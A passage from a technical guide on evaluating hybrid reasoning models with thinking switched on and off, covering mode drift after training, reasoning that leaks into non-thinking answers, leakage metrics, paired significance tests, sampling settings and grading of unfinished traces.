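The case for real improvement is stronger on token use. In the paper, Qwen3-8B after GRPO scored 0.472 with thinking off, using 9,300 tokens per answer. The original model scored 0.557 with thinking on, using 17,800 tokens. The trained model reached 85 percent of that accuracy with about half the tokens, which may mean it learned to reason more concisely. Testing this would require comparing it with the original model's thinking mode at several equal token budgets, as the paper recommends.

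The MATH scores provide little evidence about whether such training can raise non-thinking accuracy above thinking accuracy, because a model that starts at 94.5 percent has almost no room to improve. The harder AIME problems leave more room, and the evidence from them favours drift. Neither exaggerating the weight change nor steering an already trained model raised non-thinking accuracy above the original model's thinking accuracy.

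### Comparing all four cells

For an on/off comparison, it matters more that the non-thinking mode has moved than whether the change is drift or unlocked ability. In Liu and Honavar's GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, the average hidden state with thinking off moved 66 percent of the original distance between the modes, while the average with thinking on moved only 10 percent of that distance. Turning thinking off in such a model still puts the same four tokens in the prompt, but the resulting control condition differs from the original model's.

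The remedy is to test the original and the trained weights, each with thinking on and off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reports results for all four combinations for several kinds of training. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions.

| Qwen3-8B, accuracy in percent | Thinking on | Thinking off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
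| Original weights | 63.1 | 19.3 | 43.8 |
| GRPO with thinking off | 64.3 | 23.7 | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 63.0 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| Self-distillation from a thinking copy, no solution | 65.3 | 44.6 | 20.7 |
| Self-distillation from a non-thinking copy, no solution | 64.5 | 20.4 | 44.1 |

Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would conclude that thinking adds 13 points. The original model shows a benefit of 44, and the thinking scores are almost the same in both. Nearly the whole change is in the non-thinking column, and one can calculate it as a difference between differences:

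$$(A^{on}_{1} - A^{off}_{1}) - (A^{on}_{0} - A^{off}_{0}) = (A^{on}_{1} - A^{on}_{0}) - (A^{off}_{1} - A^{off}_{0})$$

Here *A* is accuracy, and the labels 0 and 1 mark the original and trained weights. For the fine-tuned model, the right-hand side is −0.1 − 30.7, or −30.8 points. Without the original model's scores, a researcher couldn't tell whether thinking had become less useful or the model had started to reason in non-thinking mode.

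The outputs suggest the latter. After fine-tuning, about half of the non-thinking answers from Qwen3-1.7B and 4B contained a stray closing tag. In these answers, the model reasons in the first person, gives a result, closes a thinking block that was already closed, and then presents a clean solution. The GRPO models in this study never wrote such a tag, and their non-thinking accuracy rose far less than it did in the other two GRPO experiments. The experiments used different training problems and settings, and nobody has established which differences mattered. Researchers therefore can't predict the amount of drift from the training method alone.

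This table is a flawed model for one's own experiment because each mode's score comes from the checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that was best for that mode, so the two scores in a row may come from different weights. A controlled comparison must take both scores from the same checkpoint, chosen without looking at the difference between modes.

The benefit of training may also be limited to the mode used during training. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned from a copy of itself while both had thinking off. The gains did not consistently carry over when thinking was turned on afterwards. A study that reports results for only one mode would miss this as well.

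Drift can also be present before it shows up in accuracy. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute α by running them on a few dozen fixed answers, which takes much less compute than generating thousands of new ones. There is no accepted threshold for α, but the trained Qwen3-1.7B, with an α of only 0.21, already wrote answers nearly twice as long as before.

Developers may prefer to prevent the drift. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) separates the two modes in the model's architecture rather than through training alone, and reports cleaner non-thinking answers with no loss in thinking mode. This would make the "off" setting more dependable, but if each mode has some weights of its own, an on/off difference no longer comes from the prompt alone.

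## Checking whether the non-thinking answers still contain reasoning

The empty thinking block keeps the model from writing its trace there, but doesn't limit what it writes next. *HyperThink* (2026) points out that non-thinking answers can still include a step-by-step solution. This visible leakage occurs in models as released by the developer, and further training can increase it. A researcher who overlooks it may mistake a score the model reached by reasoning for one it reached by answering directly.

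In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. With thinking off, the model wrote the equation (2W)² + W² = 125 in its answer, solved it to get W = 5 and L = 10, and gave the area as 50. A script that searched for text between thinking tags would find none, although the answer contains the whole derivation.

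### Length and reflection words in Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues, whose accuracy figures for Qwen3-8B appeared earlier, also measured the model's output length and counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The table gives each result with thinking on and then off. The last row compares the number of reflection words relative to output length in the two modes.

| Qwen3-8B, thinking on / off | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
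|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 4,384 / 958 | 11,395 / 4,062 | 7,451 / 1,365 |
| Reflection words, all answers together | 83,703 / 646 | 12,184 / 184 | 66,152 / 616 |
| Words per token with thinking off, as a share of the rate with thinking on | 3.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the older model without a thinking mode, wrote 703, 1,729 and 775 tokens on the same tests and never used a reflection word. Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers are longer and contain some reflection words, but only rarely. The 646 reflection words on MATH500 come from about 5,000 answers, so at most 13 percent of those answers contain one.

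Wang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, label the outputs of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B as no reasoning, explicit reasoning (inside the thinking block) or implicit reasoning (the block is empty but the visible answer contains reasoning or reflection). They report that it labeled 92 to 100 percent of non-thinking outputs as implicit reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark.

That range is less informative than it looks. *Path-Lock Expert*, a later paper from the same group, reprints the results but says the judged outputs were ones that the word count had already flagged. If so, the judge's verdicts don't apply to the majority of answers, which have no reflection words. The judge also found no reasoning in Qwen2.5's MATH500 answers, which average 703 tokens and almost certainly contain worked steps. It therefore seems to detect hesitation and self-correction more than plain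 working.

The prompt may also have asked for reasoning, in which case a non-thinking model that shows its steps is only following instructions. In the published example, a geometry problem from AIME 2024, the user's message asks the model to reason step by step. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B numbered its steps, wrote "Wait", and answered 51. With thinking on, it gave the correct answer, 113.

### A comparison with matched training

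Qwen2.5 has different weights and training data from Qwen3, so a difference in length could reflect a newer model's style. Wang and colleagues answered this objection with the three models they trained from one base, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each on 80,000 examples with the same settings. The hybrid's examples included thinking and non-thinking ones in a ratio of about five to four.

| MATH500 | Accuracy (%) | Mean length (tokens) | Reflection words |
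|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on thinking only | 86.7 | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Hybrid, thinking on | 86.1 | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Hybrid, thinking off | 77.4 | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Trained on non-thinking only | 53.1 | 430 | 0 |

With thinking off, the hybrid wrote nearly seven times as much as the model trained only on direct answers. The base and the type of non-thinking material were the same, so the extra reasoning must come from the thinking examples. (The AIME figures in the same comparison appear to come from a different experiment, so only the MATH500 results are usable.)

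However, this hybrid leaks much more than Qwen3. Per token, it used 93 percent as many reflection words with thinking off as with thinking on, compared with 3.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. The experiment shows that hybrid training can cause leakage, but we can't use it to estimate how much a released model leaks.

The amount of reasoning in non-thinking answers also depends heavily on how the model is trained. In further experiments, Wang and colleagues got shorter non-thinking answers by using more data, taking the thinking and non-thinking examples from different questions, raising the share of non-thinking examples, and teaching the model to reason before introducing non-thinking mode. Qwen3 was also taught to reason first, which may be one reason it leaks less.

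### Three measures of visible reasoning

Lei and colleagues developed more precise measures and applied them to six models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They compared six conditions.

| Condition | Thinking | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | on | none |
| Thinking off | off | none |
| Step by step | off | "Think step by step." |
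| Soft | off | permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict | off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefilled answer | off | the answer itself already begins "The answer is", followed by an open answer box |

Gemini's lowest setting was "minimal", which may not turn thinking off completely. The prefilled condition covers only the three Qwen models and DeepSeek, because the team could not confirm that the other two models would continue a half-written answer.

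For each output, let *Q* be the question and *T* all the visible text before the final answer. The three measures are averages over *N* outputs:

$$\text{ETR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[T_i = \varnothing], \qquad \text{QRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos\big(\phi(Q_i), \phi(T_i)\big), \qquad \text{EIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(Q_i, T_i)$$

The Empty-Thinking Rate (ETR) is the share of outputs that give the answer in the requested format, with no text before it and nothing substantial after it. Question–Pre-answer Relevance (QRel) measures how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. An embedding model φ turns the text and the question into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if there is no text before the answer.

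The Explicit Inference Rate (EIR) is the most useful of the three for checking a control. A judge, GPT-5.5, reads the question and the text but is not told the model, the condition or whether the answer was correct. It assigns one of five labels: generic or off-topic, paraphrase only, relevant but without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. *J* is 1 only for explicit reasoning, which includes calculating, comparing, eliminating options or drawing a conclusion from evidence. A single line of arithmetic counts, but "The correct answer is" doesn't. The judge must also quote the passage that supports its label.

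Five people checked these measures on 600 outputs from the thinking-off and strict conditions. On average, they agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8 percent of the time about whether an output contained explicit reasoning. That figure includes 198 outputs with no text before the answer, on which agreement was automatic. Agreement on the other 402 was about 98.2 percent. The human ratings of relevance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with QRel. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, applied the same labels to the full set of outputs, and its rates were slightly lower but showed the same pattern.

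*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. The team tested 25 configurations of models that accept images, each with thinking on and off. Their judge looked for draft analysis, self-correction or thinking markers in the answer shown to the user, and did not count a concise, polished explanation. It also checked for three other faults: repetition, contradictions and reasoning put on for show. Non-thinking answers had at least one of the four faults more often than thinking answers, by as much as 48.6 percentage points in one configuration. The team chose prompts that tend to provoke such faults, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

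The rectangle solution would probably count as a clean answer under that narrower definition, but under EIR it counts as reasoning. A reported leakage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### Results by question type

Lei and colleagues used two benchmarks for each of three question types. BoolQ and StrategyQA have yes-or-no questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro have multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K and MATH require the model to produce an answer itself.

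| Outputs with explicit inference (%) | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5.2 | 45.6 | 99.7 |
| Thinking off, strict instruction | 0.1 | 5.4 | 62.0 |

With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9 percent of its open-ended answers. Turning thinking off therefore gave nearly direct answers to yes-or-no questions but almost no direct answers to open-ended ones. The pooled rates mostly reflect Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which produced about three quarters of the outputs, and other models can differ a lot. On multiple-choice questions, for example, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 37 percent of answers and Qwen3-235B in 69 percent.

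Both open-ended benchmarks are mathematics, so the subject could explain part of the pattern. To separate the effects of subject and format, the team gave Qwen3-32B numerical questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, each in three formats, with thinking off.

| Same questions, Qwen3-32B | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit inference (%) | 36.9 | 87.0 | 90.1 |
| Answer only (%) | 62.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
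| Accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 |

Giving the model a proposed answer to confirm or reject made a large difference. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised the inference rate by only three points, because the model already calculated in most of its multiple-choice answers. So the much larger gap between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks in the main results seems to come mainly from how much calculation the questions need. Subject also matters within ordinary MMLU. Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 60 percent of its science and mathematics answers but only 4 percent of its humanities answers.

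### The cost of answer-only prompting

The strict instruction reduces visible reasoning, but on open-ended questions it also reduces accuracy. Across the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled, the share of answer-only outputs rose from near zero to about 40 percent, and accuracy fell by about 15 points on average.

| Effect of the strict instruction | GSM8K: answer only (%) | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: answer only (%) | MATH: change in accuracy |
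|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | +0.1 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2 | −49.0 | 26.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 | +0.9 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8 | −25.1 | 60.9 | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | −22.7 | 99.8 | −28.5 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept reasoning despite the instruction and lost almost no accuracy. The other three followed it at least in part and lost about 25 points on average. The 15-point figure therefore understates how much accuracy these models lose when they answer directly. Testing only Qwen3-4B and measuring only accuracy would wrongly suggest that it solves school mathematics just as well without reasoning.

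Prefilling the answer is more forceful, because the model has to give an answer before it can write any working. Lei and colleagues scored only the contents of the first answer box. On open-ended questions, mean accuracy for the four models fell from 83.8 percent with thinking off to 32.8 percent with prefilling. Some of this loss comes from the awkward format. Across all question types, DeepSeek left the box empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable in a third of its outputs. The method also doesn't always prevent the model from reasoning first. In one published case, Qwen3-235B wrote a complete calculation inside the box. Qwen3-4B usually gave an answer and then reasoned anyway, often arriving at a different answer.

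### Separate weights for each mode

*Path-Lock Expert* tries to prevent leakage by changing the model's architecture. Each layer of a language model contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. The researchers replaced each feed-forward network with two copies, one for thinking and one for non-thinking. The last `/think` or `/no_think` command in the prompt selects the copy that every layer uses for the whole answer. Both modes share attention and the other components. The model needs about 1.67 times as much storage, but no more computation per token.

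During fine-tuning, each example updates only the copy for its own mode. The training set had 27,000 thinking examples and 27,000 direct answers, and the team excluded direct answers that contained reflection words. To isolate the effect of the architecture, the team also trained an ordinary model on the same examples from the same non-hybrid Qwen3-4B-Instruct checkpoint.

| AIME 2024 | Ordinary architecture | Separate feed-forward networks |
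|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, thinking off (%) | 35.3 | 44.7 |
| Mean length, thinking off (tokens) | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| Reflection words per answer, thinking off | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy, thinking on (%) | 60.0 | 61.3 |

The non-thinking answers became shorter, more accurate and much less hesitant. But the model still used 4,101 tokens to reach its AIME answers, which are whole numbers below 1,000, so it was not answering directly. The design seems to remove second thoughts more than worked steps. A version built on Qwen2.5-7B used no reflection words on GPQA, but its non-thinking answers there averaged 3,857 tokens, about 950 more than the ordinary model's.

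The reflection counts also differ between tables. For the released Qwen3-4B on AIME with thinking off, the paper gives 0.17 reflection words per answer in one table and 2.54 in another, with very different output lengths. The two runs presumably used different settings, so these counts are comparable only within a single experiment.

### How leakage changes the measured benefit

Visible leakage usually makes thinking look less useful than it is. Let $A_{on}$ be accuracy with thinking on and $A_{direct}$ the accuracy the model would have if every non-thinking answer were direct. If a share ℓ of the non-thinking answers contains visible reasoning, which raises accuracy on those questions by *g* on average, the comparison gives

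$$A_{on} - A_{off} = (A_{on} - A_{direct}) - \ell g$$

Leakage lowers the measured benefit by ℓ*g*, the part that has moved into the non-thinking answer. In Wang and colleagues' matched training, the thinking-only model beat the non-thinking-only one by 33.6 points on MATH500, while the hybrid scored 8.7 points higher with thinking on than off. The first gap is between two sets of weights, so the difference of 25 points is only a rough guide to how much leakage lowered the measured benefit.

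Lei and colleagues' results on StrategyQA give cleaner evidence because the weights stay fixed. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave only an answer to every question and scored 71.3 percent. When the prompt also said "Think step by step", only 6 percent of outputs were answer-only and the score rose to 75.7 percent. Adding that sentence to the non-thinking prompt would therefore make the benefit of thinking look 4.4 points smaller. The difference was 5.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.5 points for Qwen3-235B.

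*g* can also be zero or negative. The same sentence slightly lowered all three models' accuracy on BoolQ, where the answer is usually in a passage in the prompt. Two of Wang and colleagues' training recipes, both applied to Qwen2.5-7B, also had different effects on different tests.

| Thinking off | MATH500, standard recipe | MATH500, improved recipe | MMLU-STEM, standard recipe | MMLU-STEM, improved recipe |
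|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection words | 5,917 | 522 | 24,653 | 4,017 |
| Accuracy (%) | 63.2 | 63.6 | 81.0 | 60.6 |
| Measured benefit of thinking (points) | 22.7 | 23.2 | 3.7 | 24.1 |

On MATH500, the improved recipe removed most of the second thoughts without changing accuracy, so the second thoughts had contributed little. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, non-thinking accuracy fell by 20 points while accuracy with thinking on stayed nearly the same, so the benefit of thinking rose from under 4 points to 24. A researcher with only the first model would have concluded that thinking hardly helps on these questions.

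### Two kinds of control

Visible reasoning in the answers is a fault in the experiment only if the researcher wants to remove all written reasoning, not just the separate trace.

A control with **no separate trace** turns thinking off with the official switch and accepts whatever the model writes. It measures what thinking mode adds to the answers users would otherwise get. This is the right control for a company choosing between the two settings, or for a study of whether thinking mode makes a model less safe in practice. If an answer includes a few worked steps, the researcher should report the leakage but leave it in place, because users would see those steps too.

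A control with **no visible reasoning** also requires the model to give only its answer. It measures what written reasoning adds, wherever the model writes it, and suits research on how much a model can work out before it produces any text. A bare answer doesn't show that the model did no reasoning, since it may have done some internally.

If $A_{direct}$ now stands for accuracy in that second control, the two measurements are related by

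$$A_{on} - A_{direct} = (A_{on} - A_{off}) + (A_{off} - A_{direct})$$

The last term is the value of reasoning in the ordinary answer, if the answer-only instruction has no other effect. The thinking condition should include the same instruction so that the prompts match. The model can still reason in its trace there before giving a bare answer. Lei and colleagues' six conditions don't include that combination. Their thinking runs are also unsuitable for measuring the benefit, because the two smaller Qwen models had to stop after 4,096 tokens. On MATH, both scored lower with thinking on than off.

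The second control is much easier to achieve with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On open-ended mathematics problems, some models still write out reasoning when instructed not to, and the researcher may have to choose another model or limit the claim to the written reasoning that the instruction did remove.

### A checking procedure

The following checks apply to both controls, though the acceptable result differs.

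1. **Inspect the rendered prompts.** Print one from each condition and confirm that the empty block is there. Then read the user's message for requests such as "reason step by step", which many mathematics benchmarks include by default. Such a request is acceptable in the first control if it appears in both conditions, but it defeats the second.
2. **Count the tokens in the visible answer.** Compare them with what the task requires. An option letter needs only a few tokens, so an average of 500 suggests that the model is working something out. Look at the longest answers as well as the average, and count those that reached the output limit. A low count doesn't rule out reasoning, because one line of arithmetic may be enough to solve the problem.
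3. **Search for markers and stray tags.** Fix the list of words before looking at the results. Report the share of answers with at least one marker and also the density, which Liu and Honavar define as markers divided by generated tokens. Without that division, longer answers score higher simply because they contain more words. Read some of the matches, since "wait" may come from a question about a bus queue. Zero matches show only that the model didn't use those words.
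4. **Judge a blinded sample.** Draw non-thinking answers at random from every question type, rather than only those with markers. Hide the model, the condition and the correctness of the answer from the judge. Ask separately whether the text contains any inference and whether it reads like a draft, with second thoughts or corrections. Have people label part of the sample too. With 200 answers, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about seven points. If none of 100 answers contains reasoning, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.
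5. **Report the rates next to the accuracy.** Give them for each model and question type, together with the definition of reasoning and the judge's instructions. Keep the leaking answers in the main analysis, because deleting them would leave mostly easier questions in the non-thinking condition.

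## Running and analysing the comparison: a worked example on instruction following

Even with a sound non-thinking condition, the result of an on/off comparison can depend on the sampling settings, the token limit and the script that extracts the answer, as Senthil Kumar's study of instruction following shows. In that study, thinking slightly lowered the average score of every Qwen3 model, while the outcome changed on 10 to 20 percent of prompts.

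The test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing 834 constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a minimum number of words. A prompt passes if the answer meets all of its constraints. Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models on every prompt with thinking on and off, using the official switch, and graded only the final answers. Four of Tencent's Hunyuan models were also tested as a check on a second model family.

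### Averages and flips

A prompt is helped if it fails with thinking off and passes with thinking on, and hurt if the reverse happens. Prompts with the same outcome in both modes don't affect the change in the average, so a paired analysis needs only the flips. If *b* prompts are hurt and *c* are helped, McNemar's test compares the imbalance with what chance would produce if each flip were equally likely to go either way:

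$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Senthil Kumar reports the percentages of helped and hurt prompts but no significance test. The counts, statistics and p-values below are new calculations from those percentages.

| | Change in pass rate with thinking (points) | Helped | Hurt | McNemar statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.52 | 45 | 64 | 3.31 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.40 | 30 | 43 | 2.32 | 0.13 |
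| Qwen3-8B | −1.30 | 28 | 35 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.55 | 26 | 29 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.22 | 25 | 37 | 2.32 | 0.13 |

No single model's drop is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The 14B model is the clearest example of why the average is not enough. Its score fell by only three prompts, but 55 prompts changed outcome.

All five models did worse with thinking on, which is some evidence of a real drop under these conditions. Their combined flips are 208 hurt and 154 helped, which gives a p-value of about 0.005 if every flip is independent. But the flips may not be independent, because all five models were given the same 541 prompts, and a prompt that flips one Qwen3 model's result may well flip another's. The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts, keeping all five models' results for a prompt together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition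 Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples in the same way, keeping paraphrases of one question together. Resampling requires the outcome of every prompt, so it can't be done from published averages.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise. For Qwen3-1.7B, the standard error of the change is 1.9 points with pairing, compared with 3.0 if the two modes are treated as separate samples. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of prompts needed to detect a change δ with 80 percent probability at the 0.05 threshold:

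$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad \sigma_D^2 = \frac{b+c}{N} - \delta^2$$

At the 1.7B model's flip rate, detecting a change of 3.5 points would require about 1,270 prompts. IFEval has 541, enough to reliably detect changes of about 5.4 points in that model and 3.8 points in the 14B model, both larger than the changes observed. A non-significant result here is therefore weak evidence that thinking has no average effect.

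The choice of test also matters when the p-value is near the threshold. Kotawala describes two models whose gap has a p-value of 0.049 with the ordinary McNemar test and 0.054 with the exact version. For Qwen3-1.7B, the exact version gives about 0.08. A researcher should choose the version in advance and correct for the number of models. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

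### Flips without a change of mode

Some prompts would flip even if thinking had no effect. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, and rounding can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally likely. The rest of the answer may then differ. This happens even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Switching formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 19 percent of GSM8K problems. That is higher than the flip rate for four of the five Qwen3 models in Senthil Kumar's comparison, although the model and task differ.

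Batch size and hardware can have similar effects, because they change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations, compared with 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long traces. On the larger MATH500 set, both standard deviations were about one point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation nearly disappeared. Thinking runs may be less stable than non-thinking ones because a small rounding difference has more chances to affect the result in a long trace.

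Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 comparison with two more random seeds, and the difference between modes varied by at most 0.55 points for any model. This is a weaker check than it appears, because greedy decoding makes no random choices for a seed to change. It also doesn't show how many individual prompts flip between two runs in the same mode, the baseline needed to interpret the 10 to 20 percent.

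With ordinary random sampling, two runs in each mode are enough to estimate this baseline. Suppose prompt *i* passes with probability $p_i$ with thinking on and $q_i$ with thinking off. Two independent runs from different modes disagree with probability $p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i)$, and two thinking runs disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. If *F* is the share of prompts that flip between two runs,

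$$F_{on,off} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_{on,on} + F_{off,off}\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

where the equality holds on average. The right-hand side is zero only if thinking leaves every prompt's chance of passing unchanged. As an invented example, say 15 percent of prompts flip between modes, 12 percent between two thinking runs and 8 percent between two non-thinking runs. The excess is then 5 percent, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 22 points in a prompt's chance of passing. Two-thirds of the flips would have been there anyway.

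More answers per prompt also make the average difference more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise in sampling answers, which shrinks with repeated answers, from the noise in choosing questions, which doesn't. On the 164 problems of the programming test HumanEval, two models typically had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing and averaging over many answers lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. McNemar's test doesn't apply to averaged scores, but a researcher can subtract the two averages for each prompt and use a paired *t*-test or resample the prompts.

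### Equal or recommended sampling settings

In its model card for Qwen3-8B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode, and 0.7 and 0.8 for non-thinking mode. A top-p of 0.95 limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. Qwen also tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode, because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. Qwen's *Quickstart* repeats this warning, but neither page extends it to non-thinking mode.

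Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding in both modes. The model's developer advises against it only for thinking mode, so the choice could make thinking look worse than it is.

There is good evidence that greedy decoding harms reasoning models on hard problems. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems at low temperature, 76 percent of responses from the 1.5B R1-Distill model looped, as did 37 percent from the 32B one. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops. The study didn't include Qwen3, however, and most models looped less on easier problems. IFEval prompts are much easier than AIME problems, so they probably cause much less looping.

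Qwen's own published IFEval scores allow a more direct check. They use the same measure but each mode's recommended settings.

| Change in pass rate with thinking (points) | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding in both modes (Senthil Kumar) | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Recommended settings for each mode (Qwen) | +4.3 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +1.8 |

The sign is reversed at every size. Decoding may not be the only reason, since Qwen's scores are higher in both modes, by 9 to 14 points with thinking on and 6 to 8 points with thinking off. Qwen also penalised repeated tokens in non-thinking mode only, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking either. But given this reversal, the study is poor evidence that thinking makes Qwen3 worse at following instructions on average.

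Whether to use equal or recommended settings depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Equal settings isolate the effect of the mode at those settings. Recommended settings compare the two products as users would run them, and the difference includes the effect of the sampling. If $A_m(s)$ is the pass rate in mode *m* with settings *s*, and $s_{on}$ and $s_{off}$ are the recommended settings,

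$$A_{on}(s_{on}) - A_{off}(s_{off}) = \big[A_{on}(s_{on}) - A_{off}(s_{on})\big] + \big[A_{off}(s_{on}) - A_{off}(s_{off})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of thinking at equal settings, and the second is the effect of the sampling settings alone. Calculating both requires only one additional run, in non-thinking mode with thinking mode's settings. Those are also the best shared settings for Qwen3, because Qwen doesn't warn against them in either mode, whereas greedy decoding is a bad choice for one of the modes.

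### Unfinished traces

A thinking run can reach the token limit before it closes its trace, especially if it gets stuck in a loop. Many grading scripts handle this badly. The example code in Qwen's documentation looks for the last closing tag and, if there is none, treats the whole output as the answer, so the checker would grade the trace. The script that Senthil Kumar describes for the patching experiment deletes text between an opening and a closing tag, so it would also leave an unclosed trace for the checker to grade.

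This error would not affect all constraints equally. A trace of thousands of words will almost certainly violate a ban on commas, but it will easily meet a minimum word count. Thinking would therefore appear to harm exact formatting and help with length, which resembles the study's main finding.

The study's case counts hint that this may have happened. Testing five models on 834 constraints each gives 4,170 cases, but one analysis includes only the 3,868 with valid thinking traces. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 302, or 7 percent. Thinking reduced the number of constraints met by about 79 across the five models. If about a quarter of the 302 failed only because the script graded a trace, that alone would account for the average drop.

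With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's median answer length was 9 words shorter but its mean was 34 words longer, so a small number of very long outputs must have raised the mean. They could be unclosed traces or just long answers, and the generation logs would show which.

Senthil Kumar also gives no token limit for the main runs, though the patching runs had a limit of 4,096 new tokens. Qwen recommends an output length of 32,768 tokens for most queries.

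The best remedy is to raise the limit until almost every trace closes. The main analysis should count any output whose trace still doesn't close as a failure, since a user with the same limit would have received no answer. *A, B, C, or Stable?* handles unscored questions this way. Dropping the affected prompts from both modes would be worse, because prompts that cause very long traces are unlikely to be typical. Under either rule, the researcher should check explicitly for a missing closing tag and never pass the unfinished trace to the checker.

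### Planning and precision constraints

Senthil Kumar looked for a pattern in the flips by comparing the 25 types of constraint. Nine types did consistently worse with thinking across the Qwen3 models, including writing without commas, using only lowercase letters and ending with an exact phrase. Senthil Kumar called these Precision constraints, because a single wrong token can break them. Five types mostly improved, including writing a minimum number of words and using a letter fewer than six times. Senthil Kumar called these Planning constraints and the remaining 11 Neutral.

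| Change in constraints met with thinking (points) | Qwen3, five sizes pooled | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +5.3 | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −8.5 | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +0.6 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

The Qwen3 figures can't test the pattern, because Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints by their results on those models. A group of constraints chosen for getting worse will show a decline even if the declines are partly noise. The Hunyuan figures are a real test, because the labels were fixed before anyone looked at Hunyuan's results. All four models improved on Planning and declined on Precision, even though thinking raised the overall pass rate of three and left the fourth unchanged.

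The split is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the sorting. Rounding noise is also a poor explanation, because it should help and hurt each group about equally. But the Hunyuan models answered the same prompts, and if the grading script left their unclosed traces in place too, the error would have produced the same split in both families. Repeating the analysis without the unclosed traces would show whether this error explains the split.

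The group names also suggest more than the data support. Writing a set number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points requires planning and counting too, but these constraints are in the Neutral group because Qwen3 showed no stable improvement on them. The Planning group is therefore closer to a set of planning constraints on which Qwen3 improved than to a test of whether thinking helps models plan.

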